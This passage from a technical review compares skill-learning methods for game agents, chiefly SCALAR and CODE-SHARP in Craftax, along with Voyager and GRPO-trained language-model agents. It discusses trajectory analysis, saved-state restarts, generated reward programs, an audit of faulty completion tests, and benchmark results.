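SCALAR's main corrective step is Pivotal Trajectory Analysis. As soon as a skill has its first successes, SCALAR gives GPT-5 records of ten successful runs. Each record counts the agent's actions and lists each time its inventory, achievements or condition changed. GPT-5 compares these records with the skill's description and corrects the preconditions and effects. If the description changes, SCALAR discards the partly trained policy and restarts the skill's training.

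Zabounidis and colleagues explain why recording only what the agent had at the start and end of a run can mislead. Suppose an iron pickaxe takes 3 iron, but the planner delivers only 2. Most runs fail. In a few, more iron happens to lie nearby, and the policy collects it and makes the pickaxe. These runs start with 2 iron and end with a pickaxe, so 2 iron appears to be enough. Only the full record shows that the agent picked up a third piece on the way.

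The same example shows that learning from successes alone can mislead too, because successful runs are not typical runs. A policy that wastes wood but still succeeds could also lead GPT-5 to record the wasted wood as part of what the skill consumes. The planner would then collect more wood, and the policy would not need to learn to use less.

The corrections mattered most for quantities. GPT-5's first descriptions implied that the agent should gather 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before going for a diamond. After three corrections, the totals fell to 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the excess to GPT-5's knowledge of Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe takes 3 iron. Their instruction to estimate consumption slightly high may also have contributed. Because the agent had less to gather, the share of training steps spent on finding and mining the diamond rose from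 about 50% to about 75%.

GPT-5 has less freedom to revise the structure of a description. It is instructed not to remove a precondition merely because a run made no visible use of it, and never to remove a tool without proof in the record that the agent managed without it. These rules protect correct entries from a misleading sample, but they also preserve unnecessary ones.

When a skill rarely succeeds, GPT-5 looks at failed runs instead and suggests missing preconditions. If the agent starved or died of thirst, the instructions forbid adding "drink water" or "eat a cow" as a prerequisite, because the planner would run such a skill only once, but the agent has to eat and drink throughout the episode. GPT-5 may add items, such as a sword, that help the agent stay alive while it learns to look after itself within the skill.

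Eating a grown plant is the clearest example. The plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the tutorial does not mention that the agent must survive the wait. Success was 0% without trajectory analysis and about 91% with it. Zabounidis and colleagues say the analysis identified what the agent needed to survive. Given the limits on what GPT-5 may add, the policy probably still had to learn to eat, drink and sleep through reinforcement learning.

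### Saving states at skill boundaries

An accurate description doesn't help if the agent rarely gets to practise the skill. Entering the dungeon in Craftax takes about 500 steps, which leaves little of an episode for fighting orcs. SCALAR therefore saves the game state when the agent completes a skill's prerequisites, and starts 90% of training episodes from a saved state. Zabounidis and colleagues call this Frontier Checkpointing. Like DiRL, it assumes that training can restart from such states.

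Without restarts from saved states, the agent spent almost no training steps killing orcs or entering the Gnomish Mines. When it restarted from saved states in at least 90% of episodes, it spent more than 60% of its steps on these tasks. But at a restart rate of 99.9%, its success rate was 12 to 18 percentage points higher in training than in evaluation, probably because it had memorized the few maps it kept returning to. At lower restart rates, the gap stayed below two points.

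Starting episodes from saved states also reduces the benefit of training skills in sequence. An episode that begins after the hand-off contains none of the earlier skill's actions, so later rewards cannot correct them. If 90% of episodes start this way, the current skill's reward can correct its prerequisites in only about one episode in ten.

The standard version of SCALAR uses a network without memory, in which all skills share the first layer and each has its own later layers. On the orc-killing skill, sharing one or two layers gave about 60% success, while sharing all or none gave about 50%. Separate output layers had failed in MaestroMotif, perhaps because its skills got very unequal amounts of practice, whereas SCALAR concentrates its training on one skill at a time.

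### Results against agents without separate skills

Zabounidis and colleagues compared SCALAR with six agents that learn a single policy, four trained with PPO and two with a form of deep Q-learning. Each trained for a billion steps, and the figures are averages over five runs. All received the same information about the game, including directions to nearby blocks and creatures. The tasks with plants and diamonds are in Craftax-Classic, and the others are in the full Craftax.

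| | Eat a grown plant | Collect a diamond | Enter the dungeon | Unlock the way to the Mines | Enter the Gnomish Mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-policy agent for each task | 55.3% | 46.9% | 96.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| SCALAR | 91.7% | 88.2% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 9.1% |
| without saved states | 90.7% | 88.2% | 58.9% | 11.5% | 1.3% |
| without saved states or trajectory analysis | 0.0% | 67.3% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
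| SCALAR with a transformer, no saved states | 0.0% | 45.0% | 85.2% | 34.1% | 8.2% |

The diamond result does not depend on saved states, because the agent completes the prerequisites quickly. It depends partly on trajectory analysis, although even with uncorrected descriptions, SCALAR collected diamonds more often than the best single-policy agent. An earlier workshop version of SCALAR collected diamonds in 86.3% of episodes in the original Crafter.

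Both features matter for reaching the Mines. Removing saved states lowers the success rate from 9.1% to 1.3%, and removing trajectory analysis as well lowers it to 0.0%. Zabounidis and colleagues write that removing trajectory analysis lowers the rate from 9% to 0%, but the version that scored 0% also had no saved states. A rate of 9.1% is still low, but the single-policy agents never reached the Mines, and neither did the PPO agent that Matthews and colleagues trained for ten billion steps.

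The clearest evidence on the Mines comes from the version with a transformer, a network that remembers earlier observations. It reached the Mines in 8.2% of episodes without restarting from saved states, while PPO with a transformer never did. But it scored 45.0% on diamonds, slightly below the best single-policy agent and about half the rate of the standard version. Zabounidis and colleagues nevertheless write in an appendix that the two versions converge to similar performance on this task. The transformer version also failed completely at eating a plant, and they have not found the cause. SCALAR's advantage on the Craftax-Classic tasks therefore depends heavily on the type of network.

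The comparison also favours SCALAR because the agents trained for different goals. The single-policy agents were rewarded for all the achievements, while SCALAR trained only the skills that led to one chosen goal. When the goal was a diamond, SCALAR almost never made a sword, whereas most of the other agents' episodes included one. Zabounidis and colleagues regard this focus as part of the method because GPT-5 supplies it automatically. They also say that a version with one network shared by all skills still beat ordinary PPO, but their main results do not include that version. If so, rewarding one step at a time accounts for part of the gain. A PPO agent rewarded only for the milestones on the way to a diamond would have been a closer comparison.

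A person still has to give SCALAR its goal. Bornemann and colleagues therefore left it out of their comparison for CODE-SHARP, whose agent learned to mine diamonds without being given that goal.

### Changed recipes

To test whether SCALAR can recover from a wrong description, Zabounidis and colleagues changed one recipe at a time and measured how often the agent collected a diamond.

| Change | PPO | SCALAR without corrections | SCALAR with trajectory analysis |
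|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| iron pickaxe takes 2 iron instead of 1 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| iron pickaxe takes 2 wood | 14.8% | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| iron sword takes 3 iron | 3.1% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| crafting table takes 3 wood instead of 2 | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |

After the change to the crafting table, SCALAR's uncorrected plan was one piece of wood short, and its success rate fell from 88.1% to 0.7% because every tool in the chain depends on the table. PPO, which doesn't use skill descriptions, was barely affected. Trajectory analysis brought SCALAR's success rate back up to 86.7%.

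An error later in the chain can be almost as damaging. When the pickaxe required a second piece of iron, which is rare, uncorrected SCALAR did no better than PPO. Wood is easier to find, so when the pickaxe required a second piece of wood, the agent often collected it by chance and still succeeded in 61.0% of episodes.

The sword isn't needed to collect diamonds, and increasing the materials needed to craft it barely affected SCALAR. PPO's success rate fell to 3.1%, perhaps because PPO also gets a reward for making the sword and used its scarce iron on it.

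These results are strong evidence that SCALAR can correct wrong quantities. All four changes alter only an amount, and the order of steps that GPT-5 proposed stays correct. A recipe that required an unfamiliar ingredient, or a tool that no longer worked on its usual material, would be a harder test. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a game whose basic structure GPT-5 had already learned from similar games, and that they have not shown whether trajectory analysis can correct errors other than wrong amounts.

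### The cost of training only what the plan names

SCALAR entered the dungeon in 58.4% of episodes, while the single-policy agents entered it in 77.4% to 96.5%. An agent can reach the dungeon without fighting the zombies and skeletons above ground, so combat never appeared as a requirement in successful runs, and no skill description listed it. The single-policy agents earned points for killing these creatures and so became better fighters, which helped them survive later.

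Lack of memory explains part of the gap. Without memory, SCALAR explored by running away from creatures, which worked in open country but sent it back and forth in the dungeon's narrow corridors. The transformer version reached 85.2%, still 11 percentage points below PPO with the same type of network, compared with a 28-point gap for networks without memory. The missing combat practice therefore remains a plausible cause of both gaps.

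Trajectory analysis is poorly suited to finding this kind of omission because it identifies what was necessary for success in completed runs. Combat practice makes success more likely but isn't necessary in any particular run. To detect its value, SCALAR would have to compare agents that had practised fighting with agents that had not.

The fixed order of skills causes further losses later in the game. The standard version unlocked the way to the Mines in 35.0% of episodes but entered them in only 9.1%. The agent must kill eight orcs to unlock the way, and it starts looking for the entrance only after killing the last one, whereas a human player would look while fighting. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest letting a learned selector choose among skills whose order doesn't matter.

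SCALAR also needs the game to report its state in symbols, such as inventory counts and block types. GPT-5 can correct the number of wood pieces in a description, but it cannot add a condition if the programmer has not provided a symbol for it. Robots and agents that see only images would need another system to produce these symbols. Restarting from saved states is also seldom possible outside a simulator.

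For settings where safety matters, Zabounidis and colleagues propose using the descriptions to disable actions that a skill never requires, which could guarantee that the agent never takes them while running that skill. Omissions from the descriptions would then do more harm. An agent can currently learn to do something the skill's description leaves out, such as defending itself on the way to the dungeon, but it could not if the actions it needed were disabled.

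## CODE-SHARP: a library that writes its own skills and rewards

Unlike SCALAR, which trains only the skills that lead to a goal chosen by a person, CODE-SHARP starts without a goal. A language model reads the game's source code, proposes skills the agent could learn next, and writes a short program for each. The agent trains only on the rewards these programs produce. Bornemann and colleagues wanted to avoid the hand-built interfaces that earlier open-ended agents depended on, such as Mineflayer, which has roughly 13,000 lines of JavaScript.

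### How the library finds the next skill

Each skill σ has three parts:

- φ, the completion test, takes the current and previous game states and returns true or false.
- ψ is an ordered list of pairs. Each pair consists of a condition cᵢ and a skill uᵢ from the library that can make the condition true.
- ρ is the agent's current success rate at the skill.

The conditions are the skill's preconditions, and the skills paired with them are its prerequisites. These pairs connect all the skills in the library into a graph without cycles.

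The system draws one skill from the library as the target. To decide what the agent should do in state s, it applies a recursive rule:

T(σ, s) = T(uᵢ, s), if cᵢ is the first condition of σ that fails in s

T(σ, s) = σ, if every condition of σ holds in s

The rule starts at the target skill and checks its conditions. If any fail, it moves to the prerequisite for the first failed condition and repeats the check there. The first skill it reaches whose conditions all hold is the active skill. One goal-conditioned policy performs all the skills, and at each step it receives the game state and an embedding of the active skill's name.

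In CODE-SHARP, the rule runs again at every step of the game, so a skill loses control as soon as the state changes the route, even halfway through. An ordinary option keeps control until it stops, and Plan4MC makes a new plan only after each skill. Dietterich's taxi agent performed best when he similarly let it choose again at every step.

### Tracing a stone pickaxe

Bornemann and colleagues print the 93 skills from one of their longest runs. Seven of them are enough to make a stone pickaxe:

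| Skill | Conditions in order, with the skill that satisfies each | Completion test |
|---|---|---|
| CraftStonePickaxe | 1 wood (MineWood); 1 stone (MineStone); table nearby (PlaceCraftingTable) | pickaxe of stone level or better |
| MineStone | any pickaxe (CraftWoodPickaxe); stone nearby (FindStone) | at least 1 stone |
| CraftWoodPickaxe | 1 wood (MineWood); table nearby (PlaceCraftingTable) | any pickaxe |
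| PlaceCraftingTable | 2 wood (MineWood) | table nearby |
| MineWood | tree nearby (FindTree) | at least 1 wood |
| FindTree | none | tree within two blocks |
| FindStone | none | stone within two blocks |

Suppose that a table uses up two pieces of wood and each pickaxe one, and that the nearest stone is some distance from the trees. With CraftStonePickaxe as the target, the rule gives the following sequence:

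| Situation | Failed conditions the rule follows | Active skill |
|---|---|---|
| nothing in hand, no tree nearby | wood → tree nearby | FindTree |
| tree nearby | wood | MineWood |
| 1 wood | stone → pickaxe → table → 2 wood | MineWood |
| 2 wood | stone → pickaxe → table | PlaceCraftingTable |
| table placed, no wood left | wood | MineWood |
| 1 wood, table nearby | stone → pickaxe | CraftWoodPickaxe |
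| wood pickaxe, no wood left | wood | MineWood |
| wood pickaxe, 1 wood | stone → stone nearby | FindStone |
| stone nearby | stone | MineStone |
| 1 wood, 1 stone, table out of range | table → 2 wood → tree nearby | FindTree |
| tree nearby | table → 2 wood | MineWood |
| 2 wood, 1 stone | table | PlaceCraftingTable |
| second table placed, no wood left | wood | MineWood |
| 1 wood, 1 stone, table nearby | none | CraftStonePickaxe |

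The agent gathers six pieces of wood and builds two tables. If it had walked back to the first table, it would have needed only four pieces. The rule depends only on the present state, so it doesn't account for the agent needing the table again. SCALAR avoids the problem by having the agent carry enough wood for another table.

In return, the rule lets the agent recover from accidents without special provision. If the agent spends its wood on a sword, the first condition fails and the rule routes the agent back to MineWood. The reward machine for the same task would need an extra transition for this case.

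The language model's instructions put lasting conditions, such as owning a tool, before positional ones, such as standing near a table, so that satisfying a later condition doesn't undo an earlier one. The pickaxe entry follows this order, but placing a table still undoes the first condition by using up the wood it requires. The printed test for MineWood already holds when the agent has one piece of wood and needs a second, so the agent could collect the reward without mining unless the code checks for an increase in wood.

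### The reward and what the agent practises

When the active skill's completion test passes, the agent receives the reward

α = min( 1 / (ρ + ε), 10 )

and otherwise it receives 0. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A skill with a success rate of 95% gives a reward of about 1.05, one with a rate of 50% gives 2, and any skill below about 10% gives the maximum of 10. The agent earns a reward for each prerequisite it completes on the way to the target, as well as for the target itself.

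Bornemann and colleagues scale the rewards because extra practice alone can't focus training on a difficult skill. Every attempt to make an iron pickaxe includes attempts at its prerequisites, most of which the agent already performs well. The scaling lowers the reward for familiar steps and raises it for the new one.

The policy receives the name of the active skill but not of the target skill, so it cannot directly tell whether it is mining stone for a pickaxe or for a furnace. Later rewards can still influence earlier actions because training continues across the hand-off between skills. However, the policy can only learn to finish in a place that suits the following skills on average. Dietterich accepted a similar limitation in MAXQ so that other tasks could reuse each subtask.

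An episode continues after the agent reaches its target. The system draws a new target when the agent completes the old one or makes no progress for 200 steps, and it favours skills for which the agent is unusually well placed. A skill's weight in this draw is

1 / product of (ρₖ + ε) over the prerequisites k whose conditions already hold.

Suppose the agent is beside an orc in the dungeon, holding a sword. If it succeeds in 50% of its attempts to reach the dungeon, 20% of its attempts to find an orc and nearly all of its attempts to make a sword, the weight for killing an orc is about 1 / (0.5 × 0.2 × 1) = 10. A skill whose conditions are all unmet has a weight of 1. The agent therefore practises in rare situations while they last, whereas SCALAR saves the game state and returns to it.

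### How a skill enters the library

Each round of discovery has four stages:

1. **Proposal.** The language model proposes ten skills in randomly drawn categories. Every condition must have a skill in the library that can satisfy it. If there is none, the model has to propose that simpler skill instead. Its instructions also rule out single actions, such as turning once, and vague goals that any object would satisfy.
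2. **Code.** The model turns each proposal into a Python program.
3. **Judgment.** Acting as a judge, the model selects at most two candidates. They must be correctly specified, feasible with the agent's present skills and different from what the library already contains. If a selected program fails to compile, the model gets three attempts to repair it.
4. **Trial training.** A copy of the agent trains on the whole library plus the candidates. A candidate enters the library if its success rate rises by more than 0.05 between the first and last evaluations. Later prompts include a list of the failures.

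The cycle of proposing, coding and judging comes from *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a system that compares each new task with the most similar tasks in its archive. One reason to judge a task after writing it is that language models are often better at evaluating ideas than at producing good ones.

The threshold of 0.05 admits a skill whose success rate rises from 2% to 8% but rejects one that rises from 97% to 99%, which the agent could practically do already. Trial training rejected 7.1% of the judge's selections in Craftax-Classic, 11.7% in XLand-MiniGrid and 18.9% in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. However, trial training measures each candidate's success rate with the candidate's own completion test, so a candidate with a faulty test can also pass if the agent learns to trigger that test more often.

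### Mutation without retraining

The language model also revises skills already in the library. The system picks a skill with probability proportional to 1 − ρ, so it picks weak skills most often, and the model writes five variants. Its instructions suggest adding helpful prerequisites or replacing poor ones, reordering the conditions, removing unnecessary conditions, and adjusting quantities. In the pickaxe example, raising the wood requirement could save the agent a return trip.

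Testing a variant requires no training. The policy is given the active skill's name but not its conditions or prerequisites, so changing these affects which skills become active and when, but requires no new learning. The system runs the existing policy with each variant and keeps the best one if it succeeds more often than the current version.

In the long experiment described below, this process produced about 20 improved skills per run, and their average success rate rose from 24.3% to 41.0%. For example, the first version of one skill sent the agent down to the dungeon to kill an orc before it had made a stone sword. The improved version had the agent make the sword first. Picking the best of five measured rates favours variants that were lucky, so some of these gains may be smaller than they look.

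When the model mutates a skill, it isn't allowed to change the completion test. Without this restriction, a variant could win by making success easier to claim. But the restriction also means that mutation can't fix a wrong test.

### OMNI and ELLM

Bornemann and colleagues compare CODE-SHARP with two earlier methods that also choose their own goals and train an agent from scratch.

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM. At each step, a language model reads a text description of the agent's situation and suggests goals, such as chopping a tree. A captioner program describes what the agent has just done. The reward is the similarity between this caption and the closest suggested goal, if that similarity exceeds a threshold. In the paper's version of Crafter, 64.9% of the suggestions were sensible, suited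 to the situation and achievable. ELLM needs captions that match the environment, and it does not record which goals depend on others.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) chooses tasks that the agent can learn and that a person would find interesting. It starts with a curriculum that favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. This curriculum wastes time on minor variations, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, so a language model labels the boring tasks and the system multiplies their probability of being chosen by 0.001. In a version of Crafter with the survival requirement removed, an agent trained this way learned 14 of 15 interesting tasks, while an agent trained with the curriculum alone learned 9. In a later version of OMNI, the language model also invents tasks and writes each one as a fixed sequence of states, and the agent gets its reward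 only after completing the whole sequence.

### Results without a given goal

The table gives median success rates over each environment's achievements, with means in brackets. For the "flat programs" row, a language model rewrote every CODE-SHARP skill as a complete list of steps.

| | Craftax-Classic | XLand-MiniGrid | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-SHARP | 94.8% (67.2%) | 79.2% (61.6%) | 66.7% (56.1%) |
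| Flat programs | 38.9% (44.2%) | 6.1% (22.8%) | 33.3% (44.0%) |
| OMNI | 15.8% (39.2%) | 2.2% (19.3%) | 0.0% (20.1%) |
| ELLM | 8.1% (39.8%) | 29.7% (45.4%) | 0.0% (22.0%) |

Agents in Craftax-Classic trained for 100 million steps, and Bornemann and colleagues removed the list of 22 achievements from the text given to CODE-SHARP's language model. CODE-SHARP's median there is six times OMNI's, but its mean is only 1.7 times as high. The individual achievements explain the difference:

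| Achievement | CODE-SHARP | Flat programs | OMNI | ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a stone pickaxe | 99.7% | 53.2% | 77.9% | 0.0% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 94.7% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect a diamond | 16.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Eat a cow | 65.7% | 57.1% | 85.9% | 94.1% |
| Defeat a zombie | 13.5% | 1.2% | 86.3% | 97.3% |
| Wake up after sleeping | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 85.0% |
| Place a stone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
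| Eat a grown plant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CODE-SHARP exceeded 94% on 12 of the 22 achievements, all of which involve gathering materials or making things. The median falls among these 12, so it would stay the same even if the other ten, which include everything to do with eating, drinking, sleeping and fighting, dropped to zero. CODE-SHARP never woke up from sleep, placed a stone or ate a grown plant, and ELLM did better on seven achievements. The results are therefore strong evidence that CODE-SHARP can teach long crafting chains, but much weaker evidence that it covers what a player needs to do.

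The evaluation method may explain some of the low scores. To test each achievement, the researchers ran the discovered skill whose name was closest to it in meaning. CODE-SHARP scored 89.2% on collecting wood, lower than its score on making an iron pickaxe, even though the pickaxe requires wood. Poor name matches could also explain part of the failure on sleeping or placing stones.

CODE-SHARP and ELLM may also have relied on language models of different quality, which complicates the comparison between them. Querying a language model at every step would have cost too much, so for Craftax-Classic the researchers reused responses that ELLM's designers had published.

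In XLand-MiniGrid, the rules for combining objects change in every episode. A red key, for example, may come from any of 18 rules. A CODE-SHARP skill can contain a separate condition for each rule, and each condition counts as satisfied unless its rule applies in the current episode. The skill then directs the agent to the ingredients it needs in that episode. CODE-SHARP picked up the red key in 37.5% of episodes, compared with 7.5% for ELLM. OMNI's fixed sequences can't adapt, which probably explains its low median.

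The researchers used AI2-THOR to test whether CODE-SHARP could work without source code. The simulator's code was too long for the language model, so the model received only the kitchen's initial state. Before running the test, the researchers wrote 98 achievements for it, and 69 take only one or two interactions, so the median mainly measures short tasks. CODE-SHARP averaged 34.2% on the 23 achievements that take three interactions and about 5% on the six that take four or more, although it cooked a sliced potato, which takes six, in 16.7% of episodes.

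### What the flat programs compare

The flat programs used the same trained policy, skill names and completion tests as CODE-SHARP, but chose the active skill differently. CODE-SHARP's entry for mining stone lists only a wood pickaxe as a prerequisite, because the pickaxe's own entry covers the earlier steps. The flat version has to list wood, table and pickaxe. Using the same policy makes the comparison fairly clean, but the result combines two effects: the flat programs adapt less to the current state, and the language model makes more mistakes when it writes the longer lists.

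The Craftax-Classic figures suggest that the mistakes matter a good deal. With flat programs, the agent collected stone in 20.0% of episodes but made a stone pickaxe, which requires stone, in 53.2%. It collected coal, which requires the same wood pickaxe as stone, in 78.2%. The agent could evidently mine, so the flat program for stone probably contained an error. CODE-SHARP's format may help largely because the language model has less to write and many entries can reuse a correct one.

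### Minecraft recipes without the source code

Bornemann and colleagues also ran CODE-SHARP on Craftax-Classic without the source code, using a smaller, newer language model, Qwen3.5-27B. The model still received a description of the game's state and the things in it.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| With source code | 73.3% | 96.3% |
| Without source code | 62.3% | 96.8% |

The median rose slightly, but the system never produced working skills for iron tools or diamonds. The language model had filled in the missing information with Minecraft's recipes, which differ from those in Craftax. GPT-5 had made the same kind of mistake in SCALAR, but trajectory analysis corrected the amounts.

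CODE-SHARP has no equivalent step. Mutation can adjust quantities, but only for skills in the library. If a wrong recipe keeps the agent from ever succeeding, the skill shows no learning gain, so it doesn't enter the library and can't be mutated. The list of failed proposals may lead the language model to try something else, but in these runs that wasn't enough.

### An audit of the completion tests

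The agent trains only on generated rewards, so Bornemann and colleagues checked whether the generated completion tests measured what they were supposed to. They wrote a correct test by hand for each skill admitted to the library, then ran a fixed policy for at least 150 episodes and compared how often the generated and handwritten tests reported success.

They found errors in 9.6% of the admitted skills in Craftax-Classic and none in XLand-MiniGrid or AI2-THOR. All the errors were in skills for killing creatures. The generated tests counted a creature as killed when it disappeared, but the game also removes creatures that are out of the agent's sight. An agent could therefore earn the reward for killing a zombie by walking away from it. Since all the errors were in these skills, their error rate must be much higher than 9.6%.

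This flaw is a plausible cause of the 13.5% success rate on zombies, though the audit doesn't establish it. The way the skill directs the agent to zombies could also contribute. In the library printed from the long run, the zombie skill requires a zombie nearby and, if there isn't one, sends the agent to find stone, which does not bring a zombie into view.

The audit compares overall frequencies, so it would miss a test that reported success in the wrong episodes but about as often as a correct test would. It also detects only flaws that the policy triggers, so it would miss an error that the agent has not yet learned to exploit.

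It did not cover the long run, and some of that run's printed tests are doubtful. For example, one skill is meant to take the agent from a dungeon corridor into a new room. Its precondition is that no torch is present, and it counts as complete once a torch is present. An agent would also pass by stepping back into the room it just left or by placing a torch in the corridor. Dietterich had to rule out the first error by hand in his hallway maze.

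The audit counted two skills as duplicates only if their tests, conditions and prerequisites all matched. It found such duplicates only in AI2-THOR, where they made up 4.6% of the library. The printed library also contains many skills that partly overlap, including three for finding water in the Gnomish Mines that share a completion test. Having several ways to reach the same result can be useful, but the number of skills overstates how many different things the agent has learned to do.

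### Ninety skills in the full game

In the long experiment, CODE-SHARP ran on the full version of Craftax for about three days, with 100 rounds of proposals and 2 billion training steps. It discovered an average of 90 skills per run. Early skills involve trees, water and tools, and later ones build on them to explore the dungeon and the Gnomish Mines.

Some combinations of skills were inventive. The Mines are dark, so CODE-SHARP created a skill for walking to the edge of the lit area and another for placing a torch there. Each new torch moves the edge outwards, so alternating between the two skills makes the agent explore, although neither reward is explicitly for exploration.

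Bornemann and colleagues measure the complexity of a skill as 1 plus the complexities of its prerequisites. FindTree has a complexity of 1, MineWood 2, PlaceCraftingTable 3, CraftWoodPickaxe 6, MineStone 8 and CraftStonePickaxe 14. The average rose throughout the run, as expected if new skills build on old ones. But a higher figure does not always mean a harder skill, because the measure counts MineWood each time it appears among a skill's direct or indirect prerequisites, and unnecessary prerequisites also raise the total.

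CODE-SHARP tests the library by having a language model write a program that selects skills for each of four benchmark tasks, much as in MaestroMotif. Each task has 5 to 11 milestones in a fixed order, and its score is the geometric mean of their success rates.

| | Crafting | Dungeon | Mines | Navigation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-SHARP | 66.5 | 87.4 | 35.6 | 12.7 | 50.5 |
| Agent trained on the game's rewards, then fine-tuned on each task | 58.1 | 77.1 | 39.2 | 17.3 | 47.9 |
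| Flat programs | 16.4 | 31.0 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 14.1 |
| Agent trained only on each task | 5.3 | 38.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 12.2 |
| Language model acting directly | 10.8 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

CODE-SHARP roughly matched the fine-tuned agent without training on the game's own rewards or on the benchmarks. It did clearly better on the dungeon task, where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, and clearly worse on the navigation task. The intervals overlap on the other two tasks. Both agents rarely reached the deepest milestones. CODE-SHARP found the enchantment table at the end of the navigation task in 0.1% of episodes, and the fine-tuned agent found it in 1.6%.

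All the agents played with a minimum health level that kept them from dying early. This makes the comparison between them fair, but it also removes most of the effect of CODE-SHARP's main weaknesses in Craftax-Classic, fighting and looking after itself. For the same reason, its 59.8% rate of reaching the Mines in the navigation task is not comparable with the 9.1% that SCALAR achieved under the normal rules.

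### The contribution of the training method

The researchers then trained agents on the finished library while removing parts of the training method one after another:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 50.6 |
| without favouring skills for which the agent is well placed | 31.9 |
| also without scaling rewards by success rate | 21.2 |
| also with a new episode for every target | 13.5 |

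The largest drop came from the choice of targets, although the size of each drop depends on the order of removal. In the last version, an episode ended after 300 steps or as soon as the agent reached its target, so the agent had little chance to practise anything deep in the dungeon. This agent had the same skill library but scored about as low as the agents trained only on the benchmarks. So good skill descriptions were not enough by themselves, and much of CODE-SHARP's result depends on when the agent practises each skill.

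Besides supplying the source code, people wrote the skill categories, the program template and the four kinds of mutation. The template has separate branches for rules that vary between episodes, which suit XLand-MiniGrid particularly well. Writing these parts is less work than building an interface for each game, but new environments might require further changes to the prompts.

### The diamond comparison with SCALAR

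Bornemann and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2026, a month before SCALAR appeared. The current version compares CODE-SHARP with SCALAR on collecting diamonds in Craftax-Classic. After the five agents had trained for 100 million steps without a goal, the researchers trained them for another 200 million using only the diamond skills and their prerequisites. Their success rate rose from 16% to 63.2%, compared with SCALAR's 45% after a billion steps.

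The version of SCALAR that scored 45% uses a transformer. Bornemann and colleagues chose it because their own agent also uses one, and they label it as the transformer version. Zabounidis and colleagues reached 88.2% with their standard network. The comparison supports only the claim that, with similar networks, CODE-SHARP collected diamonds more often after fewer steps. It does not show that CODE-SHARP is the better method for collecting diamonds, since SCALAR's best version is 25 percentage points ahead.

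CODE-SHARP's language model could also read the exact recipes in the source code, while SCALAR's had only a tutorial to start from. The step count may also favour CODE-SHARP. In each round, the copy of the agent used to test new candidates trains for as many epochs as the agent itself. If the 100 million steps leave out this training, discovery took up to about twice as many steps. The total would then be roughly 400 million, still well below SCALAR's billion.

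## Language-model agents that store skills as code or text

In CODE-SHARP, a language model writes the skills and a separate network learns to perform them. In other agents, the language model also does the acting. Their skills are programs that the model runs or short texts that it reads before a task, and any training updates the language model.

### Programs that a language model writes and judges

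Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an early agent of this kind. It played Minecraft with OpenAI's GPT-4, and its makers trained no network weights. A skill entered the library in five steps:

1. **Proposal.** GPT-4 suggested a task that suited the agent's inventory, surroundings and past successes and failures. Its general instruction was to discover as many different things as possible.
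2. **Retrieval.** A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, wrote a rough suggestion for solving the task. The five stored skills whose descriptions had embeddings closest to that of this suggestion and the latest feedback from the game went into GPT-4's prompt.
3. **Code.** GPT-4 wrote a program such as craftStoneShovel(), which could call the retrieved programs. It then revised the program using error messages and feedback from the game, for example that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks.
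4. **Judgment.** A second copy of GPT-4 read the task and the agent's state, decided whether the agent had succeeded and, if not, suggested what to change. After four rounds without success, the agent moved on to another task.
5. **Storage.** The library stored the approved program under the embedding of a short description.

The judge serves as the completion test only while a skill is new. The library stores the program and its description, but no test that later programs could run after calling it. If the judge wrongly approves a faulty program, later programs could therefore build on it. Wang and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the judge did not accept spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

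Removing the judge reduced the number of different items the agent discovered by 73%, more than removing either of the other two kinds of feedback. Wang and colleagues explain that the judge determines whether the agent should move on or try again.

The library mattered more over time, and without it the agent's discoveries levelled off. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds needed to reach each goal, with the number of successful runs out of three in brackets.

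| Goal | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| *Starting with an empty library* | | |
| Wooden tool | 6 (3) | 7 (3) |
| Stone tool | 11 (3) | 9 (3) |
| Iron tool | 21 (3) | 29 (3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1) | never (0) |
| *In a new world, with the library from earlier play* | | |
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) |
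| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) |

The difference between one diamond tool in three runs and none could easily be due to chance. The results in the new world are all in the same direction, but the counts exclude the rounds the agent had already used to build the library.

### From trained policies to advice

Voyager could improve only by adding programs, because GPT-4 itself stayed the same. Since late 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train the model that reads and writes the library. Most of them use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the rewards:

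advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes everything the model wrote in an above-average attempt more likely, and everything it wrote in a below-average attempt less likely.

Each skill in SCALAR and CODE-SHARP comes with its own completion test and reward. In the systems trained with GRPO, a text skill might be "collect the wood and the stone before you go back to the table". This is advice to one shared model, which can follow it fully, partly or not at all. The skill has no marked start or end, so there is no hand-off where a test could run, and usually the only reward is for the whole task. A skill stored as a program does have a start and an end, but it can finish without an error and still not achieve its purpose.

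It is therefore hard to tell whether a skill contributed to a success, and the systems differ mainly in how they deal with this.

### SAGE: training on pairs of tasks

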